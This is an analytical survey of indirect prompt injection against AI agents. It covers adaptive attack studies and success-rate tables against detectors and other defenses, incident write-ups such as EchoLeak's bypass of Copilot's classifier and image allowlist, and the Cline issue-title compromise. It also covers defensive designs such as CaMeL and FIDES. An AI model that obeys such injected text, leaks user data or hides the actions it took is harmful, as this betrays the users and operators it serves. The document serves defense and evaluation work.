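*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the promising ones and revises them. In a search attack, a language model revises the texts. In a learning attack, the attacker also trains that model, rewarding it when a text works. Gradient attacks, such as GCG, use the target's weights to pick tokens. People can also run the loop by hand.

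### Eight defenses, with full access

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested defenses against an attacker who had the weights of the agent and the defense, knew the prompts, and could optimize a separate string of tokens for each of 100 InjecAgent cases. The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

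The eight defenses were ProtectAI's detector, a language model used as a detector, a perplexity filter, a warning, delimiters, sandwiching, paraphrasing and training on failed attacks. Each defense faced a version of the attack adapted to it. Against a detector, for example, the string also had to make the detector label the text harmless.

Without a defense, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. The defenses mostly lowered these rates, for example to 12% for the trained Vicuna agent. Attacks adapted to the defenses succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense on both agents. ProtectAI's detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

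Much of the attacks' success came from adapting to the particular defense. When Zhan and colleagues optimized strings against the undefended Llama agent, 8% of the attacks survived paraphrasing, compared with 54% when they optimized against the paraphraser too.

This test shows that the defenses can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would fail in practice, because few attackers have the weights of a company's agent or know exactly what the user will ask. The strings also targeted only the agent's next action, and they did little to help the second step of the data thefts succeed. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure utility or test any combination of defenses.

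### The same defenses under static and adaptive attack

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the attacker a more realistic task. The attacker had no access to Gemini's weights and had to find one text that worked across 500 conversations, each with a different passport number to steal. In every conversation, the user asked Gemini to summarize a calendar invitation.

One study tested eight defenses of Gemini 2.0 twice. The static test used three methods to build attacks against the undefended model, then replayed those attacks against the defended model. The adaptive test used the same methods to build attacks directly against the defended model. The table shows the highest attack success rate among the three methods.

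| Defense | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 68% | 98% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 82% |
| Paraphrasing | 77% | 95% |
| Warning after the tool output | 6% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75% |
| The model checks its own response | 44% | 66% |
| Classifier that reads the tool output and the response | 68% | 15% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3% |

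Adaptive attacks succeeded more often than replayed ones against six defenses and less often against two. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defended models give the attack search too poor a signal to guide it, so it gets stuck even though working attacks exist. An attacker can use either method, so the higher figure in each row is the one that matters. A team that ran only the adaptive test would have reported a 15% attack success rate for the first classifier, even though replayed attacks succeeded 68% of the time.

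Two defenses held up in both tests, the warning and the second classifier. The warning, which told the model not to reveal private information, could also stop it from sharing data when the user wants it to. The second classifier never reads the attacker's text, so that text can't mislead it directly. Its task was also easy, because a user who asks for a summary has no reason to want the event changed. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning and the classifiers probably fit this simple setting too closely.

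The team's results for Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on injections, show that replaying old attacks can be misleading. Attacks built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the team used its strongest method to build new attacks against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar task, they succeeded 94.6% of the time.

### Twelve defenses and 500 people

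Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They tested eight of them on AgentDojo, where the search attack had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases and could write new text for each case. The static attack used AgentDojo's own template.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
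|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so the 0% attack success rates in that model's columns are not evidence that any defense works. A low attack success rate in another defense paper could have the same explanation.

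PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but it cut Gemini's utility on AgentDojo from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if its threshold were set to give an acceptable false-positive rate.

Attack success against Meta-SecAlign, the eighth AgentDojo defense, rose from 5% with the static template to 96% with the search. Learning-based attacks broke StruQ in every case tried, and they made the detector Data Sentinel miss injections while the model carried out the attacker's task. The remaining two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time.

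More than 500 people also attacked the AgentDojo defenses in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each combination. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

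Success rates per submission aren't a valid way to rank the defenses in this competition. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked without a defense and 23.8% worked with Prompt Guard 2. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Participants chose how much effort to put into each challenge, and some may have reused texts that had already worked.

### Success by number of attempts in 2026

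*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and control of a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final message.

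Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and also hid it, so these rates are lower than they would be in a test that counts the action alone. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those.

Small chances of success add up over many attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants made 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If those attempts had been independent, the same rate would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. Participants broke 13 (35%), compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The successes against Claude Opus 4.5 were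 concentrated in those 13 scenarios, so a developer should report the share of scenarios broken as well as the success rate per attempt.

Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The researchers call their success rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to target.

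In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in a web browser. They started from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered, mostly on live websites, and let an automated attacker revise each one up to 64 times using feedback from the agent. The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks in which the attack succeeded. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something beyond the agent's answer, for example by sending an email.

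| Agent's model | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 64 attempts, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

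The static column doesn't help in choosing a model. Kimi K2 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 5 in that column, but it was the easiest of the seven models to attack under adaptive attack. The last column is more relevant to an inbox agent. Sonnet 5 did far better than the other models there, though attackers still succeeded against it about one time in thirteen. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 as agents, but tested them only against the original injections.

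Email may be particularly hard to defend. In *Divide and Inject*, adaptive attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 37% of the time in an email environment, 7% on GitHub and never in Slack. Against the older GPT-4.1, they succeeded 70%, 41% and 89% of the time, respectively. Judging by the percentages, each figure appears to come from only about 27 attacks, so the differences between environments are uncertain.

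Adaptive tests are becoming routine. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method from a study of 14 models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated its competition several times in 2026, and Reflection, Beam's developer, entered the model in a three-week public bug bounty against agents in production software. Replaying old attacks remains a poor substitute for adaptive testing. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 suggests that new attacks would narrow the gap between the two models.

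### What a real attacker has

Nasr and colleagues' search for successful attacks needed little computing power, although they assume the attacker has a large supply. Defenders of filters can fairly object that such tests are too generous to the attacker, and Nasr and colleagues say they aren't measuring how hard a defense is to break. But when their search succeeded, the median number of attempts was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

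The objection about feedback is stronger. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the detector's score after every attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees no score, may never learn whether the attack worked, and can't reset the inbox and try again. Sending two hundred strange emails might also attract attention.

An attacker can rehearse on a downloaded copy of the detector, or open an account with a commercial assistant and send attacks to their own inbox. An attack that works in rehearsal may still fail against the real target. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but those reruns used the identical conversation. Keeping the defense secret gives limited protection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it.

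Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but how useful they are depends on the model behind the detector. The original injections in Chen and colleagues' test are a fair sample of what opportunists put on web pages, and the seven models followed them in at most 4% of tasks without any filter. If one page in a thousand contains such an injection and the agent obeys 2% of them, a detector that catches 70% at a 1% false-positive rate would prevent one or two successful attacks for every 999 false alarms. The detector would help an agent built on a weaker model more, because that agent would obey more of the injections.

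### Do stacked filters multiply protection?

If one filter misses 30% of injections and a second also misses 30%, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 9%. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is 30% only if the filters fail independently. If both were trained on similar examples, a text that gets past one is more likely to get past the other, and the combined rate can reach 30%.

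Current models tend to fail on the same tasks. If failures in the BrowseSafe++ test were independent, multiplying the seven adaptive success rates would give the share of tasks on which attacks succeed against every model. That calculation gives about 12%, but the actual share was 28%. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, on roughly 314 tasks, and on 284 of those they also succeeded against all six other models. Chen and colleagues used a separate text to attack each model, so this overlap shows that the same tasks are vulnerable across models, but not that a single text would work on all of them.

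Dziemian and colleagues tested whether the same attack text works on different models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, though attacks ordinarily succeeded no more than 8.5% of the time on any model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. If filters behave like these models, putting a weak filter behind a strong one adds little protection, because an attack that gets past the strong one will usually get past the weak one too.

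Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of guardrails, but give no separate figures for these. Their results do include one kind of combination, Meta-SecAlign running behind a detector, which the table compares with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. The median covers only successful searches.

| Added defense | Llama 3.3: ASR | Llama 3.3: median attempts | Meta-SecAlign: ASR | Meta-SecAlign: median attempts |
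|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 96% | 37 |
| ProtectAI | 94% | 22 | 94% | 61 |
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 22 | 95% | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 22 | 82% | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 64% | 93 |
| MELON | 95% | 13 | 84% | 77 |

The second layer barely changed how often attacks succeeded, except perhaps with MELON, but it made the attacker work two to six times as long. The extra work helps somewhat if the attacker has to send each attempt to a real inbox, but hardly at all if they can test attempts beforehand.

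Shi and colleagues report the best result for combining defenses. In the calendar task, their strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained Gemini 2.5 and 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning. If the two defenses failed independently, the attack would succeed about 10% of the time against both together, but the measured rate was 6.2%. However, the warning accounted for nearly all of the protection, and the rates for the separate defenses come from different models.

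A second filter adds false alarms whether or not it catches attacks that the first one misses. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless outputs, independently of each other, flag about 2% between them. In a task with 20 outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 18% to 33%. Before adding the second filter, a team should run an adaptive attack against the first, collect the texts that get through, and count how many the second one catches. It should then attack the two together, since a real attacker would. A second classifier trained on similar injections is a poor choice for the second filter. A check that reads only the user's request and the planned action has a better chance of catching what the first filter missed, because the attacker's text never reaches it.

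## What filters did in deployed products

An attack in a benchmark usually succeeds as soon as the agent obeys the planted instruction, but an attacker targeting a product may still have to get past limits on what the agent can send, open or run. Researchers have documented several incidents from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to follow an attack from one control to the next.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

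Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee one email, an attack they named EchoLeak. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, and the researchers made the email long and varied so that many different questions would retrieve it.

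The table follows the discoverers' account, by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

| Control | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep planted instructions from reaching the model | The email seemed to address its human reader and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | The software didn't recognize a less common way of writing links |
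| Approved list of image sources | Stop the browser from loading images from unknown sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address for the attacker |
| Source references | Tell the user which documents an answer used | The planted text got Copilot to leave the email out |

A link leaks data only if the user clicks it, but the browser requests an image automatically when it displays the answer, and the image's address can contain the stolen text. The list of approved domains blocked the attacker's server at first, so the researchers searched those domains for a service that would forward the request. One in SharePoint worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, but one in Teams required no action from the victim.

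Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get data out. Displaying an image worked, and it needed nobody's approval.

Ravia attributes the classifier's failure partly to a shortage of realistic training data, since injections can be on any topic and in any tone or language. Ravia also proposes a different warning sign, text from outside the organization that directs the model to data inside it. Aim Security built a commercial guardrail on this idea, so it had an interest in finding existing ones inadequate. The sign also appears in harmless messages, such as a customer's request for a copy of last month's invoice, so a filter would still need to know what the user asked for.

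Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. These changes restrict what can enter and leave Copilot without relying on a classifier to recognize the next well-disguised email. Reddy and Gujral also suggest that tagging outside text and telling the model not to obey it could have blocked the attack. That seems optimistic, because delimiters did little to help most of the models tested on AgentDojo.

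EchoLeak was a demonstration on a real product. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

### Browsers that thought they were playing a game

In June 2026, the security firm LayerX published BioShocking, an attack on AI browsers. It presents a request for sensitive data as part of a game with its own rules, so that the agent stops applying its usual ones. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists ChatGPT Atlas and Comet among the browsers affected. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June.

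This was also a demonstration, and it tested whole products. A leak shows that no filter, model training or later control stopped the attack, but not which of them should have. The method is still informative because developers of chat-era defenses had years to prepare for role-play, an old jailbreak technique, yet moving it into a browser was enough to make it work again on six products.

A different flaw affected the user's click, which many products treat as permission. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, waits for a click before it starts any of nine built-in tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found the extension didn't check whether the click was real. Another installed extension could forge one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user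 had turned on "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happens silently. No injection filter would have helped, because the attack didn't use planted text.

### Cline and the issue title

The best-documented incident of 2026 involved Cline, an open-source coding tool, and reached real users. On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort new issues, which are public bug reports. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and could execute shell commands, edit files and browse the web. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the software pasted the issue's title into the agent's prompt without filtering it.

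In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan tested an injected title on a copy of the project, and Claude installed the attacker's package in every attempt. In the Gray Swan competition, only 0.5% of attack attempts on the same model succeeded. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but Cline's design may explain part of the gap. The title arrived inside the prompt, where a model's instructions normally appear, so any training to treat tool outputs as untrusted may not have applied.

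Cline had restricted the agent's GitHub permissions, so the agent couldn't publish software itself. But the agent shared a cache (files that automated jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them and steal that job's publishing credentials. The attacker could then use the same credentials to publish the versions that ordinary users install.

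adnanthekhan reported the problem on January 1 and made it public on February 9 after getting no useful reply. Cline then removed the agent the same day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and replaced its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorized version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

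That version stayed up for about eight hours. grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) counts about 4,000 downloads, though one machine can download a package more than once. Cline states that the release delivered no malicious code and never affected its code editor extensions, which have millions of installations. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline has since switched to publishing to npm with OpenID Connect through GitHub's automation. Each publishing job can then prove its identity without a long-lived token that could be stolen.

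The attacker probably got the token through the injection, but this has not been proven. The grith.ai article presents it as fact. adnanthekhan found signs of a poisoned cache in jobs from January 31 to February 3 and calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

A detector on the issue titles might have caught a crude attack, but it would also have faced many harmless issues with instructions to install something or run a command, which people include to show how to reproduce a bug. Removing the agent's shell access would have been more reliable, and an agent that only labels issues doesn't need it. adnanthekhan recommends this, along with keeping caches out of any job that holds publishing credentials.

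Other coding agents had similar weaknesses. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes Comment and Control, an attack that the researcher Aonan Guan demonstrated with two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University. The attack could take over security and automation agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through text in GitHub comments. In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposts, Anthropic replied that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the command that Guan had used to read secrets from running programs, and added security advice to the documentation. This fix is narrow, because a shell usually offers several ways to read the same information.

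### What surrounds the classifier

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. All its classifiers are probabilistic, so Microsoft doesn't rely on blocking every injection and tries to design its products so that a successful one does no harm.

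The table combines that account with Microsoft's security documentation for Copilot and its 2026 changes to email filtering.

| Where the control sits | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Email delivery | Scans incoming messages and quarantines suspected injections | Probabilistic |
| Before the model reads outside text | Prompt Shields, a classifier, scans the text, and spotlighting marks it as untrusted | Probabilistic |
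| Access to data | Permissions and sensitivity labels limit what Copilot can read | Deterministic |
| Copilot's answer | Blocks known ways of leaking data through images and links | Deterministic |
| Actions such as sending email | Requires the user to start or approve them | Depends on the user |

The email filter is the newest of these. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that hidden text in a message can enter Microsoft's search index and reach Copilot from there. Microsoft therefore now tries to stop such messages before they reach the mailbox. According to *MC1422060*, its notice to administrators, the filter treats a detected injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines the message automatically. The filter is on by default for eligible customers.

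When email is scanned at delivery, one check protects every assistant that later reads the mailbox. But the filter runs before the user makes a request, so it has to assess the email without that context, and EchoLeak's email was written to pass that kind of check. False alarms also do more harm here, because quarantine hides a message from the user as well as the agent, while a detector inside the agent hides it only from the agent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an organization that receives 100,000 harmless emails a day would have 100 of them quarantined. Administrators can report mistakes and allow particular senders, but someone first has to notice that a message is missing.

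Deterministic controls have a different weakness, because their guarantee covers only the routes their designers thought of. EchoLeak got past two rule-based controls without relying on chance. One rule missed a way of writing links, and the other trusted a service that forwarded requests. Microsoft says it now looks for variants of each reported leak.

Microsoft describes a covert channel that can leak data without a link or an image. An attacker observes whether the agent has called a certain tool, and each call or non-call reveals one bit. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so 20 observations would reveal it (log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20). This would be too slow to be practical for stealing a document, but an attacker may need only the login code.

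User approval is the strongest protection for an inbox agent that sends email. In Outlook, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to approve the text and send it. This would stop the attacker in the email example from getting private documents sent out unnoticed, provided the user reads the draft and checks its recipient. But the agent also can't answer routine mail while the user is away.

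Other vendors also look beyond classifiers. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, and OpenAI's guidance doesn't count on classifiers to catch well-developed attacks.

### What attackers are doing in 2026

Reports of real attacks are increasing, but most come from companies that sell protection against them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security vendor Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for attacking agents this way.

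Microsoft, which sells security products, observed ordinary companies using a milder technique. They publish links that open an AI assistant with a prefilled prompt, written to influence what the assistant remembers and which sources it later recommends. A defense built for chatbots would scan this text because it arrives as the user's prompt, but would probably detect nothing forbidden in a request to remember a company. Microsoft notes that the technique's effectiveness varies by platform and has changed over time.

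Large, reputable companies can also inject prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company had used these prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures. A filter that trusted well-known domains would have let them through.

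These findings show that people plant injections, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents obey them, because web scans include pages that no agent visits and prompt monitoring includes attempts that the model ignores. An operator deciding whether to use a detector needs to know what share of its own agent's tool outputs contain an injection, since that share determines how many alarms are real. The operator could estimate the share by having people review a random sample of outputs, but if only one in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of 10,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none.

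Successful attacks are even harder to count. In EchoLeak, the answer shown to the user didn't cite the malicious email, so a victim would have had little reason to report anything. Microsoft could more easily look for signs of the attack, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. An agent that can contact any website may leave no such record unless its operator keeps one.

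### What official bodies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, made the argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C sees detectors, marks and training as attempts to add one from outside.

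David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone can trick into using privileges they don't have themselves. On this view, developers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and limit the tools with ordinary software. Microsoft similarly advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

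The NCSC's David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. The first warning applies most directly to lists of phrases. It applies less to trained classifiers, which can recognize wordings they weren't trained on, though EchoLeak got past one by rewording. David C still recommends measures that make attacks harder, such as marking untrusted text.

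David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the logs may show the failed ones. This works best against attackers who can't test their attacks on their own accounts first.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called the indirect form "generative AI's greatest security flaw", according to Reddy and Gujral. Both judgments are about how serious the risk is and don't show how much a filter can reduce it. David C of the NCSC writes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after all these measures, it may not be a good use for a language model.

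## Separating privileges so that a missed injection can do less

Filters, marks and training are all meant to stop the agent from obeying the attacker's email. None of them works every time, so a developer also has to limit what happens when the agent obeys. In privilege separation, the component that reads untrusted text cannot choose or authorize consequential actions. The attacker's email may still fool the model that reads it, but that model cannot send the documents.

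*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects this approach to two ideas from 1970s computer security. Under Biba's integrity model, a program that has read untrustworthy data may no longer change trustworthy data. Anderson's reference monitor is a small piece of software that checks every access and can't be bypassed or altered. In the inbox agent, a model that has read a stranger's email therefore can't send mail on its own authority, and ordinary software enforces this rule at every tool call.

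*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) collects designs that limit what a missed injection can do. They range in complexity from adding one model call to replacing the agent's whole control loop.

### A tool filter

A tool filter acts before the agent opens any email. A model reads the user's request and lists the tools the task needs, and the software removes the others for the rest of the run. If the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the agent keeps only the tool that reads mail, so it has no tool for sending mail when it reaches the attacker's email.

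Once the filter removes a tool, the agent cannot use it, whatever it reads, but the filter doesn't limit how the agent uses the remaining tools. If the user wants a summary sent to a manager, the agent keeps the sending tool, and an attacker's instruction can lead it to use that tool with a different address. Li, Cao and Xiao separated AgentDojo's attacks into 524 that need a tool the user's task doesn't and 85 that reuse one of the task's own tools with different arguments. The filter stopped far more of the first kind.

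The filter also has to choose tools before anyone knows what the task will require. Suppose the user asks the agent to answer an email and attach a certain file. The agent may have to search a cloud drive for the file, and it can't finish the task if the filter has excluded the search tool. If the user instead asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email asks, the filter has no information about which tools the agent will need.

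### Willison's two models

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into a planner, which chooses the tool calls but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries data between them. It stores each tool output under a name and passes only the name to the planner.

In the inbox example, the planner requests the unread mail, and the software stores the twelve emails as `emails`. The planner then has the quarantined model summarize `emails`, and the software stores the answer as `summary` and shows it to the user. The attacker's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything.

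This protects the planner as long as no untrusted text reaches it by another route, but it doesn't protect the summary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A false summary would get through the same way.

The design doesn't protect extracted values either. If the user wants to reply to a supplier's latest email, the planner might use the quarantined model to extract the supplier's address. An attacker's email could make that model return the attacker's address instead, and the planner would then call the intended email tool with the attacker as the recipient.

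Costa and colleagues tested a stripped-down version in which the planner could pass stored values to tools but could not query a quarantined model. With GPT-4o, none of AgentDojo's attacks truly succeeded. However, when the four environments are weighted by their number of tasks, the agent completed only about 46% of harmless tasks, some of them by guessing, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent.

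### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), controls extracted values too. Its planner writes a whole program from the user's request before anything reads the mail. If the user wants a summary sent to a manager, a simplified version of the program would be:

```
emails  = get_unread_emails()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize these", emails)
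send_email(to="manager@company.example", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.

| Value | Source recorded in the tag |
|---|---|
| `emails` | The twelve senders, including the attacker |
| `summary` | The same senders, by way of the quarantined model |
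| The manager's address | The user's request |

Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the tags against the developer's policy. One sensible policy would let the body come from anywhere but require the address to come from the user. This program passes, but if it had taken the address from an email, it would fail, and the software could then refuse the call or ask the user.

The emails can't add a line to the program, and a value can't enter a call if the policy forbids its source, but the summary can still be false. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude attacks that only change text, and they demonstrated ways to leak information without breaking a policy. For example, an attacker can trigger an error that depends on a private value and learn something about that value from whether the program stops.

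Error messages also gave an attacker a way into the planner. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which CaMeL had to book a restaurant by its rating. The program failed to convert a whole review into a number, and the error message quoted the review, including the planted instruction. The planner received this message so that it could repair the program, and it added the attacker's hotel booking to the new version.

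Ji and colleagues ran CaMeL without the policies that developers must write by hand. Those policies might not have stopped this booking, because the planner wrote the hotel's name into the program, where it would look like a trusted value. A safer implementation would give the planner only the error's type and line number.

### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe in the same paper, lets the planner choose one step at a time instead of writing the program in advance. The software gives every piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people allowed to read it. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then

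- *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules use these labels. A consequential call may go ahead only if the decision to make it is based on trusted data. Data may leave only if every recipient is on that data's list of readers. The attacker's request to send private documents breaks both rules, because the decision to send them was based on a stranger's email and the outside address isn't on the documents' lists.

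FIDES stores an untrusted output under a name whenever showing it to the planner would lower the planner's label. The planner can pass the output to a quarantined model or read it directly. If the planner reads it, the software treats all of the planner's later decisions as untrusted and blocks it from making calls that require trust.

Some tasks depend on what an email contains. If the user wants the agent to create a calendar event when someone requests a meeting, FIDES can proceed as follows:

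1. The software stores the emails under a name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and the software allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. The planner reads that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model fills in a form with the date, time and participants.
5. The planner creates the event from the form without reading it.

A choice among *k* answers carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer gives the attacker at most one bit of influence over the plan. The attacker can use that bit to trigger a false event, but not to make the agent send documents. The attacker can also choose what goes in the form, and so could put the wrong time on the calendar or invite a stranger.

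On AgentDojo, 152 injections worked against an ordinary GPT-4o agent. FIDES stopped every real violation with its policies on, but 21 injections worked with them off, because the planner could open the emails and then continue as usual. Storing text in variables reduces attacks, but the guarantee comes from checking each tool call against the policies.

The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack appears there. No developer has a list of where attacks will appear in a real inbox. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

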